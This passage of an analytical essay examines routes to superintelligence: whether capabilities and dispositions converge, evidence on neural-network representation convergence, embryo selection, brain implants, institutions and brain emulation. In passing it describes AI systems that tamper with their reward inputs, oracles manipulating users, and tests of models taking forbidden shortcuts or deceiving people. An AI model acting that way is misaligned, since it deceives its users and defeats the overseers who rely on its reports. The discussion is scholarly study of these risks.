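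The conjecture is about capabilities, and different kinds of machine can provide the same capability. For example, two civilisations could both be able to cross an ocean in a few hours, but with different aircraft. Bostrom allows that history might have important forks, after which quite different technological systems develop.

If the conjecture is true, the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future, at least in terms of capabilities. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but who will certainly have reached her destination after five.

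Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to achieve. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though they carry on with the rest of science. The conjecture could also be true but irrelevant, if development effectively ceases. The futures Bostrom considers include extinction, repeated collapse and a permanent plateau, and in each of these development might stop before it was complete.

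A stable world authority could permanently forbid machine superintelligence while allowing other research, such as work on medicine and energy. Japan's experience doesn't show that such a ban can't last, because Perry came from outside the Tokugawa government's control. A world authority would have no outsiders, so the competition that Dafoe describes would not occur. In the example of the twenty groups, replacing them with one would raise the chance of holding back from 12% to 90%.

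The authority would still have to enforce its decision, and Bostrom's point about tiny efforts suggests that enforcement would get harder. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An authority that began by watching a few large companies would eventually have to watch nearly everyone. But the trend depends partly on AI research and investment in chips, so an authority could slow it by restricting both.

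It is uncertain whether such an authority could be established. Genewein and colleagues call coordinated international rules elusive and "perhaps unrealistic", and expect national rivalry to work against any deliberate slowdown. But that is a political judgement, so the convergence claim is partly a forecast about politics. If people did establish a lasting world authority, it could prevent some possible capabilities from being developed.

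Early choices might also lock a civilisation into one path. Once a country has spread its cities out for cars, it is difficult to give them dense centres that suit pedestrians. Dafoe calls this technological momentum, but in the interview with 80,000 Hours he says that people probably overstate how much early choices decide. The path people took was usually the better one given its costs, so they would have ended up on it anyway. His example is neural networks, whose main ideas existed long before computing power was cheap enough for them to have much effect. Once any doctoral student could afford to experiment with them, somebody was almost bound to make them work.

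This argument gives good reason to think that lock-in rarely prevents a capability for ever. It offers less reassurance about everything else a civilisation builds around its machines. Bostrom says the results of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive and on the laws and culture at the time. A civilisation may also never use a capability it has.

### The abstraction barrier

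Another objection is that the kind of machine people are building now may be unable to reach superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn mainly from text and other material that people have already organised into concepts. They may be excellent at combining those concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today, but restricted to scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. People developed these ideas over centuries by observing the world, forming concepts and testing them.

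Nobody has run this experiment at full scale, so it illustrates the hypothesis without testing it. Recent results show how much AI can do with existing concepts. Besides the fluid-flow proof mentioned earlier, AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices and improved the circuits of computer chips. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI theorem proving has so far mostly explored conceptual spaces that humans supplied, and that a superintelligence might have to create new ones. A sceptic could reply that it is hard to distinguish a very original proof from a new concept.

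They also explain how AI might get past the barrier or around it. Even if each system stayed near human level, people could run millions of them, and a well-organised group might be superintelligent even if none of its members was. Or researchers could change how AI learns, letting it form its own concepts by interacting with the physical world. That would probably be slower, because faster computers don't speed up chemical reactions or biological processes.

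The abstraction barrier threatens convergence more directly than Bengio's wall does, because it might stop AI trained on human material but not enhanced people, who form new concepts as people always have. But enhanced people could then teach their new concepts to machines, or work out how to build machines that form their own. The barrier would then change the order of events but not the capabilities eventually reached.

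Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, formulated a stricter version of the hypothesis. He argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts because this takes a being with experiences. But a faithful emulation of a creative physicist would, by definition, behave as the physicist would, and that includes having new ideas. So either such emulations are impossible or computation can produce new concepts. The stricter version therefore limits both ordinary computer programs and brain emulation, and anyone who thinks brain emulation would work has a reason to reject the stricter version.

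### Whether dispositions converge too

The argument so far is about what future machines will be able to do. Someone might go further and claim that their dispositions will converge as well, so that every route leads to machines with much the same goals and behavior. The route would then affect little besides how long development took and what happened along the way.

One argument for convergence extends Dafoe's reasoning from technologies to motives. Suppose one company lets its AI systems act on their own while another requires a person to approve each decision. The first company will be faster and may drive the second out of business. Genewein and colleagues already see this kind of pressure, because human feedback is slow and expensive. They also describe the view that long rivalry between groups favours whatever makes a group more competitive, regardless of its effect on human welfare.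 If this went on long enough, only systems with competitive dispositions might remain.

For capabilities to converge, a technology only has to be available to everyone and useful enough for them to adopt it. Dispositions would converge in this way only if competition also continued after superintelligence arrived, a system's motives made a large difference to whether it succeeded, and the winners kept those motives as they changed and copied themselves. A superintelligence that gained control of the world early would face no rivals, so it could keep whatever odd goals it started with.

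Competition might also shape how systems behave without affecting what they ultimately want. A machine that cares about human happiness and one that cares about paperclips might both work hard and guard their resources while they had rivals, but they would use those resources very differently. Competition led Japan to adopt Western industry, which gave it capabilities similar to those of the United States and Britain, and several decades later it was fighting them for control of Asia.

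Another argument appeals to instrumental convergence. Even if its critics are wrong, different systems would share only the means they pursue, and their final goals would differ as much as before. This argument is also hard to combine with the argument from competition. In Tarsney's analysis, instrumental convergence is most useful for prediction when an agent can gain near-absolute power, whereas competition can shape motives only while there are rivals. Someone who relies on both arguments has to explain how the world moves from one situation to the other and which motives survive the change.

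Builders may also be able to give equally capable systems different dispositions. Genewein and colleagues compare an AI that maximises a reward signal with one that seeks knowledge. The reward-seeker might tamper with its own inputs to get the highest possible score. The knowledge-seeker would lose interest in such tampering once it understood how it worked, and would have some reason to cooperate, since agents can share knowledge without losing it. Builders could also make an "oracle", which answers questions and pursues no goals of its own, although even an oracle may have an incentive to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Economic pressure favours systems that act on their own, and these proposals are mostly theoretical, but they make it hard to argue that capability alone determines disposition.

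### Do neural networks converge as they improve?

Some experimental evidence suggests that separately trained AI systems become alike, though it concerns how they represent information rather than what they can do. A neural network turns each input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a long list of numbers. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether they give similar lists to the same pairs of inputs. If both networks give a photograph of a cat a list close to that of a tiger and far from that of a lorry, their representations have something in common.

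In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that models' representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even if one model learned from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis and suggested that the models are all approaching the same statistical picture of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to brains, treating images, text and brain activity as three projections of one underlying world. If that is right, whatever makes models more like one another should also make them more like brains.

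The hypothesis became influential. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. Other work from 2026 suggests that the way researchers measured similarity produced much of the apparent convergence.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two problems with how similarity between networks is measured. The first is that many similarity scores rise when a network uses longer lists of numbers, even if the two networks are unrelated. For a common family of scores, the similarity expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the list and n is the number of inputs tested. Larger models therefore look more alike because they are larger. The second is that researchers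 often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck. Two networks with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs, and two with 80 layers each offer 6,400.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the inputs so that the lists from one network no longer matched those from the other, and recalculated the score each time to see how much similarity to expect by chance. They repeated the search for the best layer within each shuffle, and counted only the similarity above the chance level. After this correction, the trend towards similar overall structure largely disappeared.

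Different networks still tended to place the same inputs nearest each other, though not at the same distances. Chance has much less effect on comparisons of nearest neighbours. If researchers test 1,001 inputs and look at the ten nearest neighbours of each, two unrelated networks will share about 1% of them, whatever the networks' size. So networks do converge, but on much less than a complete shared picture of the world.

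Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, asked whether models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 openly available language models, and scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the representations match. The average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model appears to settle on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after that point. The models processed the questions in similar ways but produced their answers in different ways.

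Some of their other results are stranger. Pairs of models were more alike on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same answer (0.906). They were also more alike on problems that most models got wrong than on problems most got right, except in mathematics, where the pattern was reversed. Untrained networks with random settings scored 0.864 when compared with one another, while trained ones scored 0.612.

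This last comparison makes the high scores difficult to interpret, because a network's design can produce similarity before it learns anything. Usama and Chang also relied mainly on the kind of score that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable across models of different sizes, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is harder to dismiss, because it occurs between earlier and later layers of the same models, and 89 of the 91 pairs tested showed a drop of more than 0.4. The largest model had 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and all the models tested were well behind the best systems of December 2026, so stronger models might behave differently.

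Even if two systems represented the world identically, we would know little about their dispositions. Two chess players can understand a position in the same way while each tries to beat the other. Representations record what a system takes to be similar or different, and its goals affect how it uses that information. Usama and Chang tested reasoning and not values, but their results suggest that models diverge most in the part that leads to action. Models that predict the results of actions are the most relevant to this question, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers had hardly studied convergence in them.

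The experiments also compare networks that people trained from scratch, so nearly all the evidence comes from a single route to superintelligence. Even within that route, dispositions vary. In the earlier experiment with tempting shortcuts, some systems broke the rules more than others.

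## Enhancing people and institutions first

Experiments on neural networks provide little evidence about routes that begin by making people more capable. If the convergence claim is right, enhanced people would eventually build superintelligent machines anyway, so the case for enhancing people first is that they would build them more safely. But they would also do AI research faster, which would leave less time to prepare.

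### Why cleverer people might build safer machines

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than building AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind, so engineers could build on human minds instead of starting from scratch. Most of his proposals needed no surgery. For example, he wanted teams of people and computers to enter chess tournaments, and he thought the internet might produce superhuman intelligence before anything else.

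Vinge believed that competition made superhuman intelligence impossible to prevent, but that people could still influence how it began. He had hoped to conclude that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but after going through his proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options. He seems to have been wrong that amplification was the easier route, since AI is now far ahead.

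Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, was more doubtful. He accepted that a kind person already has all the moral complexity that designers would have to build into an AI. But he argued that the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. He compared enhancing it to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the aeroplane. He also thought that enhancement would add little unless it produced minds beyond the best that already exist, because otherwise one could recruit an exceptionally clever person instead. He would not stop working on safe AI in the hope that enhanced people would do it better, because that plan fails if AI arrives first.

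In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom comes to a tentatively favourable conclusion about enhancement. He distinguishes risks that build up over time, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth, from risks that come with a particular step, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thinks creating superintelligence may be more like crossing the minefield, in which case what matters most is how well prepared people are when they create it.

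Enhancement would speed up both AI research and preparation for superintelligence. If it sped up everything equally, events would happen in the same order but sooner. Bostrom gives two reasons to expect it to help preparation more. Working out how to control a superintelligence may depend more on exceptional ability than building one does, because builders can rely more on trial and error. More capable people are also more likely to see that the control problem needs solving.

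Suppose researchers need 30 years to build a superintelligence and 40 years to learn how to control one. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they need 15 and 20 years, and control still comes too late. If it doubles the speed of AI research but triples the speed of research on control, the control research takes a little over 13 years and finishes first. But suppose 10 of the 40 years are needed for something that greater intelligence can't speed up, such as building trust between rival governments. Tripling the speed of the rest then reduces the total to 20 years, which is still five years too late.

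Bostrom recognises this difficulty and imagines a new weapon that gives every later war a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. People would need time to learn to live in peace, and if greater intelligence did not help them learn faster, it would only bring the weapon sooner. He thinks controlling superintelligence is a different kind of problem, which calls for foresight and theory more than experience.

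That was easier to believe in 2014. Researchers now run many experiments on AI systems, including tests of whether models will take forbidden shortcuts or deceive people, and these experiments take time as well as talent. But people can still switch off the systems being tested. If people get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, they may have to rely on theory for whatever earlier experiments could not cover, and exceptional ability would be most useful for that theoretical work.

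### Five considerations and one worry about growth

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, sketched five considerations about enhancement in 2013:

1. Aligned AI may be so difficult that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build it. People with IQs of 130 to 170 might still manage to build a dangerous AI, given a few more decades, plenty of computing power and trial and error.
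2. Researchers working on alignment could get ahead of everyone else if they kept an enhancement technique secret.
3. A powerful technique would probably spread widely and speed up science and economic growth in general, which might be good or bad.
4. Enhancement might make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them recognised the dangers of AI.
5. It might make AI development depend more on the designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge.

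Muehlhauser doubted that alignment required such extraordinary people. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and did not have to finish before someone built unaligned AI, which is easier. If they failed, he would blame a shortage of rationality and philosophical skill. He was not confident that either improves much with IQ above about 140, so he also doubted that enhancement would make many more people see the danger.

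His estimate holds only if there is no race, and in 2026 there is one. Even without a race, the ability to solve a problem is not all that matters. A team might wrongly believe that it had built an aligned system, and a more able team might be less likely to make that mistake.

Muehlhauser thought it would be "awfully hard" to keep a technique secret. He imagined an exception for a technique with a serious drawback, such as a 10% chance of causing cancer, which perhaps only the most committed researchers would accept. He agreed that enhancement would give understanding a larger role, but expected the effect to be too small to change the outcome. Bostrom explains that a larger role for understanding might be valuable because fast computers let people build AI by brute force without understanding it well, and systems built that way may be harder to control.

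Muehlhauser gave most weight to the general acceleration of growth and science. He leaned, with regret, towards thinking that slower economic growth would give the world a better chance of building aligned AI. This conflicts with Bostrom's hope that enhancement would help research on control more than it helped AI. If growth mainly brings more hardware and more trial and error, it could speed up AI more than research on control. Muehlhauser described his thoughts as quickly sketched and said that some of his colleagues disagreed. Nobody has measured how much extra talent would speed up each kind of research, so both views still rest largely on plausibility.

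### Whether good outcomes need more ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published in November 2025, makes the most detailed recent case for enhancement. Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, assumes that AGI built with current knowledge would kill everyone. Many researchers reject that assumption, but much of his argument needs only the weaker claim that building safe AI is harder than building dangerous AI. He gives the reasons for enhancement and leaves most replies to objections for later essays.

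Benson-Tilsen begins with the reversal test, which Bostrom had used in earlier work on enhancement. He thinks that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI. It would also be a strange coincidence if people had exactly the level of intelligence at which the risk is lowest. So making them more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

He admits that this isn't a proof, and someone with Muehlhauser's view could reject the first step, because less intelligent people might have taken centuries longer to invent AI, or never have invented it. The test seems stronger when applied only to people from now on, because a loss of intelligence would not remove the AI systems that already exist and would make people worse at handling them. Even then, the test concerns only the direction of a small change, so it can't show that a very large increase in intelligence would be safe.

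Benson-Tilsen mainly argues that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how deep, and what to do afterwards. Similarly, it is easier to make a pile of nuclear material melt down than to get usable energy from it. He concludes that making AI beneficial takes more good ideas than making it destructive, so extra brainpower should help more with making it beneficial. Trial and error also helps less with making AI safe, because a fatal mistake leaves nobody to try again.

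This is a reason to think enhancement would speed up research on control more than research on AI. But the effect also depends on where the enhanced people work. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten works on control, and that enhancement improves people's work on control twice as much as their work on building AI. If one in ten of the enhanced researchers also chose control, the balance would shift toward control, even though the other nine were speeding up AI. If only one in 25 chose it, the balance would shift toward building AI. AI companies can offer high salaries and interesting problems, so the share choosing control could well be that low.

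Benson-Tilsen answers that something is wrong with a society in which many of the cleverest people do dangerous work, and that working out how to fix it would take more brainpower. This may be true in the long run, but the enhanced people could speed up AI before they had fixed anything. He also speculates that some gifted children turn to AI because school and bullying have made them lose faith in other people, and that they would choose differently if they had more friends like themselves. He doesn't know whether this describes 4% of such researchers or 40%.

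His other replies concern motive. If millions of human geniuses were curing diseases and inventing cheap energy, people would have less reason to gamble on AI. Smarter leaders of AI companies might realise what they were building and stop. Ordinary researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were obviously more competent than they were.

These replies work best if people build dangerous AI because they misunderstand it. But competition can push people to build AI even when they understand its dangers, just as Japan adopted Western industry to avoid falling under foreign control. A leader who expects a rival to build it anyway may think that stopping would achieve nothing. Greater intelligence would help in that situation only if it helped rivals reach agreements and check that everyone was keeping them.

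### What embryo selection could achieve

The case for enhancement also depends on how much more intelligent people could become. Bostrom concentrates on genetics because he expects less from the alternatives. Adding iodine to table salt costs a few cents per person a year and can prevent a lifelong loss of intelligence, but it can't produce minds more intelligent than any that already exist. He also thinks it implausible that a drug could dramatically raise a healthy person's intelligence. If a simple chemical change could do that without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already.

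In embryo selection, a couple undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) tests the DNA of several embryos and implants the one with the highest predicted score. The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

gain = s × m(n)

where s is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos, and m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With two draws, the highest is on average 0.56 above the mean. With ten it is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. The gain therefore rises much more slowly than the number of embryos.

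Bostrom takes his figures from a 2014 paper he wrote with Carl Shulman, in which they set s at 7.5 IQ points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so its variance is 15 squared, or 225. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that common genetic variants with additive effects account for half of this, or 112.5. About half of that genetic variance occurs between children of the same parents, which leaves 56.25, and the square root of that is 7.5.

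The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) calls 7.5 points a conservative choice, because siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. But siblings' scores also differ because of upbringing and luck, which a DNA test can't predict. Bostrom gives 7.5 points as an upper limit on the genetic part, and his estimates assume complete information about the common variants. A predictor with that information would have a correlation of about 0.71 with measured IQ and be nearly perfect for this purpose.

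Real predictors are about half as accurate. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, an article in a magazine sympathetic to genetic selection, describes a company's proprietary score, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants. The score's correlation with intelligence is about 0.40 in comparisons between people from different families and about 0.36 in comparisons between siblings. The sibling figure is the relevant one because parents choose among embryos that would be siblings. Comparisons between families can also reflect differences in upbringing that go along with genetic differences. A correlation of 0.36 reduces s from 7.5 points to about 3.8.

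| Embryos to choose from | Expected highest draw, m(n) | Gain with a near-perfect predictor | Gain with a sibling correlation of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 9.6 points |

Other estimates for the best of ten embryos are similar. A critical article, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, gives 6 points. A reader commenting in Aporia got about 7 from the online calculator of Herasight, an embryo screening provider, assuming the chosen embryo always implants. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data from 2016 and 2017, put the upper limit at 9 points for predictors that use the common type of genetic data. Supporters and critics therefore largely agree on the size of the gain, but not on whether it is worth having.

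These figures are averages, and many couples would gain less. An IVF procedure usually produces fewer than ten embryos, and some don't implant. The company's score was only 64% as accurate in a sample of black Americans, so families of non-European descent might benefit less. According to the critical article, one person's result typically differs by 8 points between two tests taken a month apart, so nobody would notice a 6-point gain in a particular child.

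It would matter more across a whole population. If everyone in a generation gained 6 points and the spread stayed the same, the share of people with an IQ above 145 would rise from about one in 740 to one in 215. There would be many more gifted researchers, but none of them would have to be cleverer than the most gifted people alive now, so the gain would not meet Yudkowsky's requirement of minds beyond the best existing ones.

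Bostrom's hope for much larger gains depends on making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Technicians could then select the best embryos, turn some of their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less, so ten rounds would fit into a few years. Bostrom estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of ten rounds would add at most 130 IQ points, assuming a near-perfect predictor of intelligence. He thinks the average person produced this way might equal or slightly surpass the most intelligent person who has ever lived, and that a large population of such people could amount to a collective superintelligence.

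Scientists had produced fertile mice with this kind of technique by the time Bostrom wrote, but in 2013 one expert thought human use could be 10 or even 50 years away. The 130-point figure also assumes that genetic effects measured among ordinary people continue to add up far outside the ordinary range, which nobody can test until people that far outside the range exist.

### The long wait for enhanced adults

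Even if selection works well, its effects on society will be slow because the children have to grow up. Bostrom estimated five to ten years to gather enough genetic data, ten years for many parents to start using the method, and twenty to twenty-five years for the children to become productive. He therefore expected no significant effect on society before the middle of the century. Some of the genetic data now exists, but the other delays remain.

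Changing the genes of adults would avoid the wait, but it would require inserting genes into a very large number of brain cells and would only adjust a brain that had already developed. Bostrom expects it to be harder than selection and to achieve less.

Parents' attitudes could change quickly. Before the first IVF birth in 1978, only 18% of Americans said they would use the treatment if they were infertile, but soon afterwards 53% said they would. In 2004, 28% of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence. Bostrom expects that once some countries had shown embryo selection worked, others would adopt it to avoid falling behind. But even if every couple started using it tomorrow, there would be no enhanced adults for about two decades.

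Biological enhancement is unusually predictable because it is slow. Governments could count the selected children, follow their development and change policy long before those children held important jobs, whereas an AI company can release a new model within months. But embryo selection is also too slow to supply people to build or supervise the AI systems of the 2030s. Benson-Tilsen reports that Yudkowsky now sees enhancement as a main way out of the danger from AI, provided people first delay AGI for some time. Without a long delay, deliberate or not, AGI is likely to arrive before the enhanced people do.

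### Wisdom, values and access

Intelligence tests don't measure everything that a safe transition would require. Muehlhauser doubted that cleverer people would be more rational, and cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich's research on how people can be intelligent without being rational. Bostrom mentions a study of people whose childhood test scores put them in the top one in 10,000. They were substantially more likely than slightly less exceptional people to become professors, obtain patents and succeed in business. This is good evidence that very high ability helps people achieve things, but someone can succeed in business by taking risks at other people's expense.

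Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement is also a difficult mental task, and that people's values partly depend on what they understand. A cleverer population might also learn more from training in how to reason well. The reply is plausible for mistakes that come from not thinking something through, but less convincing for selfishness or overconfidence. He acknowledges that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs.

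Selecting for wisdom directly would require a way to measure it. Parents would also face trade-offs between traits, because the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence probably won't have the best predicted health or temperament. Repeated selection would ease these trade-offs by allowing large changes in several traits at once, but it would also give governments a more powerful way to choose traits that suited them.

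How much enhancement might change people's values depends heavily on how strong it is. An embryo chosen from ten is a child the same parents could have had by chance, so there is little reason to expect unusual motives. A gain of 100 IQ points or more would be very different. Yudkowsky warned that the danger of insanity grows as people move further from the brain's natural design. He also thought that a malicious enhanced person might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling a mind could still have with the person it once was after growing far beyond them.

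Supporters can reply that even a greatly enhanced person begins with human motives, but those motives are not always good. Vinge argued that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, and he thought that a creature built from scratch might be gentler than one with a core "based on fang and talon". Mild enhancement keeps people predictable but may not make them capable enough to solve the problem of control, while enhancement strong enough to do that makes them harder to predict because it takes them beyond the range of human experience.

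Unequal access to enhancement affects both fairness and control. One of Vinge's reviewers told him that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Bostrom considers the effects of choosing the best of ten embryos at different levels of use. If about 0.25% of births involved this selection, he expects a negligible effect on society for a generation. If 10% did, a large fraction of Harvard's students would be enhanced, and in the next generation enhanced people would dominate the most intellectually demanding professions. If more than 90% did, gains in education and income would be substantial and widespread.

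Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement would spread power if it were widely available, because a more capable majority could better restrain a dangerous minority. Governments could pay for it, as some already pay for IVF, and parents might demand it once they saw other people's children benefit. But the richest families would probably get it first, so their children would be the first enhanced people to grow up.

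Muehlhauser's idea of secretly enhancing only alignment researchers shows how hard it is to enhance people fairly while giving safety work an advantage. Sharing the technique with everyone would also give it to AI developers, but restricting it to a trusted group would give that group a lead, and everyone else would have to hope it used that lead well.

### Brain implants

Implants could in principle enhance adults, without the twenty-year wait. They also seem to offer a way to keep people involved as machines improve. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking urged people to quickly develop direct connections between brains and computers, so that machine intelligence would add to human intelligence rather than work against it.

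Bostrom pointed out that healthy people can use a computer without having it implanted. He also stressed that enhancement is much harder than treatment. A simple implant for Parkinson's disease only has to deliver an electric current to one region of the brain. In one demonstration, a patient slumped motionless in a chair stood up and did a pirouette when someone switched the current on. Yet one study found that patients with such implants did worse than others on verbal fluency, attention and verbal memory. Someone who can't move may gladly accept that risk, but a healthy researcher who hopes to think better has much less reason to.

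Getting information out of the brain was very slow when Bostrom wrote. Paralysed patients could move a cursor by thought and type a few words a minute. A better implant might read a person's inner speech, but for a healthy user this would do roughly what a microphone and speech recognition software already do. Bostrom also considered the hope that the brain might learn to use an implant by itself, as a baby's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes, but he asked why anyone wouldn't just show the same information to the eyes.

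A reader commenting on the forum post *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* is more optimistic. The reader expects doctors to start by using implants to treat blindness and mental illness, which would set a legal precedent and gradually lead to enhancement, and thinks volunteers would not be hard to find. This is a reasonable account of how society might come to accept implants, but it doesn't explain how an implant would make anyone think much better.

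By late 2026, brain implants, including Neuralink's, were still at the medical stage. If they became common, the risks would probably fall as surgeons gained experience. That would weaken Bostrom's objection about safety but not his objection about computers outside the body, which is stronger now that anyone with a phone can consult a capable AI.

An implant also wouldn't guarantee that a person stayed in control. The person would still make the decisions if the implant only supplied facts, but if it did most of the reasoning, the combined system could be no more trustworthy than the AI inside it, and the person might be unable to tell which thoughts were their own. The makers of such an implant would have to solve alignment first, whereas the hope was that enhanced people would help solve it.

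### Better institutions

In Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), Bostrom recommended making groups of people more capable by improving scientific journals, anonymous peer review and the patent system, and by strengthening norms such as the one against personal attacks in scientific debate. Such reforms could begin at once, and people could reverse any that went wrong.

Better institutions also address a weakness in the case for making individuals cleverer. If companies and governments build dangerous AI because each fears the others, the world may need better agreements more than it needs better researchers. Even brilliant rivals might still race if they couldn't check on each other. A reliable system of inspection could let rivals slow down together, even if they were of ordinary intelligence.

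Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, goes further and argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a November 2025 talk, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he described corporations, democracies and religions as superintelligent because they can do things that people can't do alone. He wants engineers to treat AI as a way of extending relationships between people. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when they are separated from people, because they lose the feedback that would keep them stable.

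Weyl uses a much lower threshold for superintelligence than Bostrom does. Doing more together than alone can't be enough, because two people can lift a sofa that neither could lift alone. By Bostrom's definition, no corporation or government is superintelligent yet. Weyl's examples are more useful as evidence of how groups can improve.

One of them is Kaizen, the system of continuous improvement that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers could not teach every worker everything about making a car, so they taught each worker the most relevant information about the wider process and their place in it. Workers could then find ways to improve their own part of the job. The managers needed to judge well what to share, but they didn't need to recruit cleverer workers.

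Another example is Polis, an online tool used in Taiwan that shows people how opinions cluster and where apparently opposed groups agree. Weyl thinks this helps create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, everyone can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child laughs and they all realise that the others see it too. Similarly, many people in competing AI companies might privately want to slow down, and learning how many others felt the same could help them.

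Both examples are encouraging, but neither comes close to testing the larger hope. A bad change to car production soon shows up in faulty cars, while a bad decision about superintelligence may give no clear feedback until it is too late to change it. Polis can reveal existing agreement, but a government or company can still ignore it, and a country that reaches a wise consensus cannot make its rivals do the same.

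Tools that improve collective judgement can also concentrate power. Bostrom suggests that reliable lie detectors could show whether political leaders were sincere, but a dictator could use them to find disloyal generals. They would also favour people who believed their own propaganda, unless someone also invented a test for self-deception. Vinge saw a similar problem with software for running meetings. It might help a team whose members shared a goal, but in politics it would strengthen whoever made the rules.

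## Copying human brains and inheriting human values

An emulated adult could start work at once, so whole brain emulation would avoid the twenty-year wait for enhanced children to grow up. It also seems to solve the problem of motives, because the copy would already care about what the original person cares about. Eon Systems (2026), a San Francisco company that hopes to upload people, describes a successful upload as "most importantly aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". The company also presents the ability to edit an upload and run it faster than real time as benefits, but each of these changes would take the copy further from the person whose values it is meant to share.

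### How to copy a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in copying a brain. Researchers first record a living animal's neurons firing, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active. After the animal dies, they cut its brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and scan them. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The researchers then write equations for the neurons and their connections, adjust them to match the recordings and run the result on a computer, ideally with a real or simulated body.

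The recordings matter because, as Mineault explains, a connectome gives the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) but not how strong each one is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Some signals also bypass the synapses. When researchers activated neurons in a worm and tested 23,433 pairs, the signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested. Yet by late 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

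A program can also imitate someone without copying their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which produces the right outputs by whatever means, from an emulation, which produces them because it works the same way inside. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if someone asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either remember or say that it didn't. The same problem could arise with values, since the model might repeat the diarist's opinions but act quite differently from the diarist in a situation the diary never mentions.

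### Progress from worms to flies

By 2026 most of the progress was in small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten complete maps | Zigzag crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; people were still correcting the map in 2025 | Holding position in moving water; control of eye position |
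| Fruit fly | 166,700 in the male brain and nerve cord | Complete | Circuits for feeding, grooming and detecting motion |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Pieces of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | No particular person's behaviour; only large test runs with simplified neurons |

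The fly map took 44 person-years of work, even with help from AI, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). At that rate, a human brain would take about 23 million person-years, so machines would have to do nearly all of the work. They are getting better at it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

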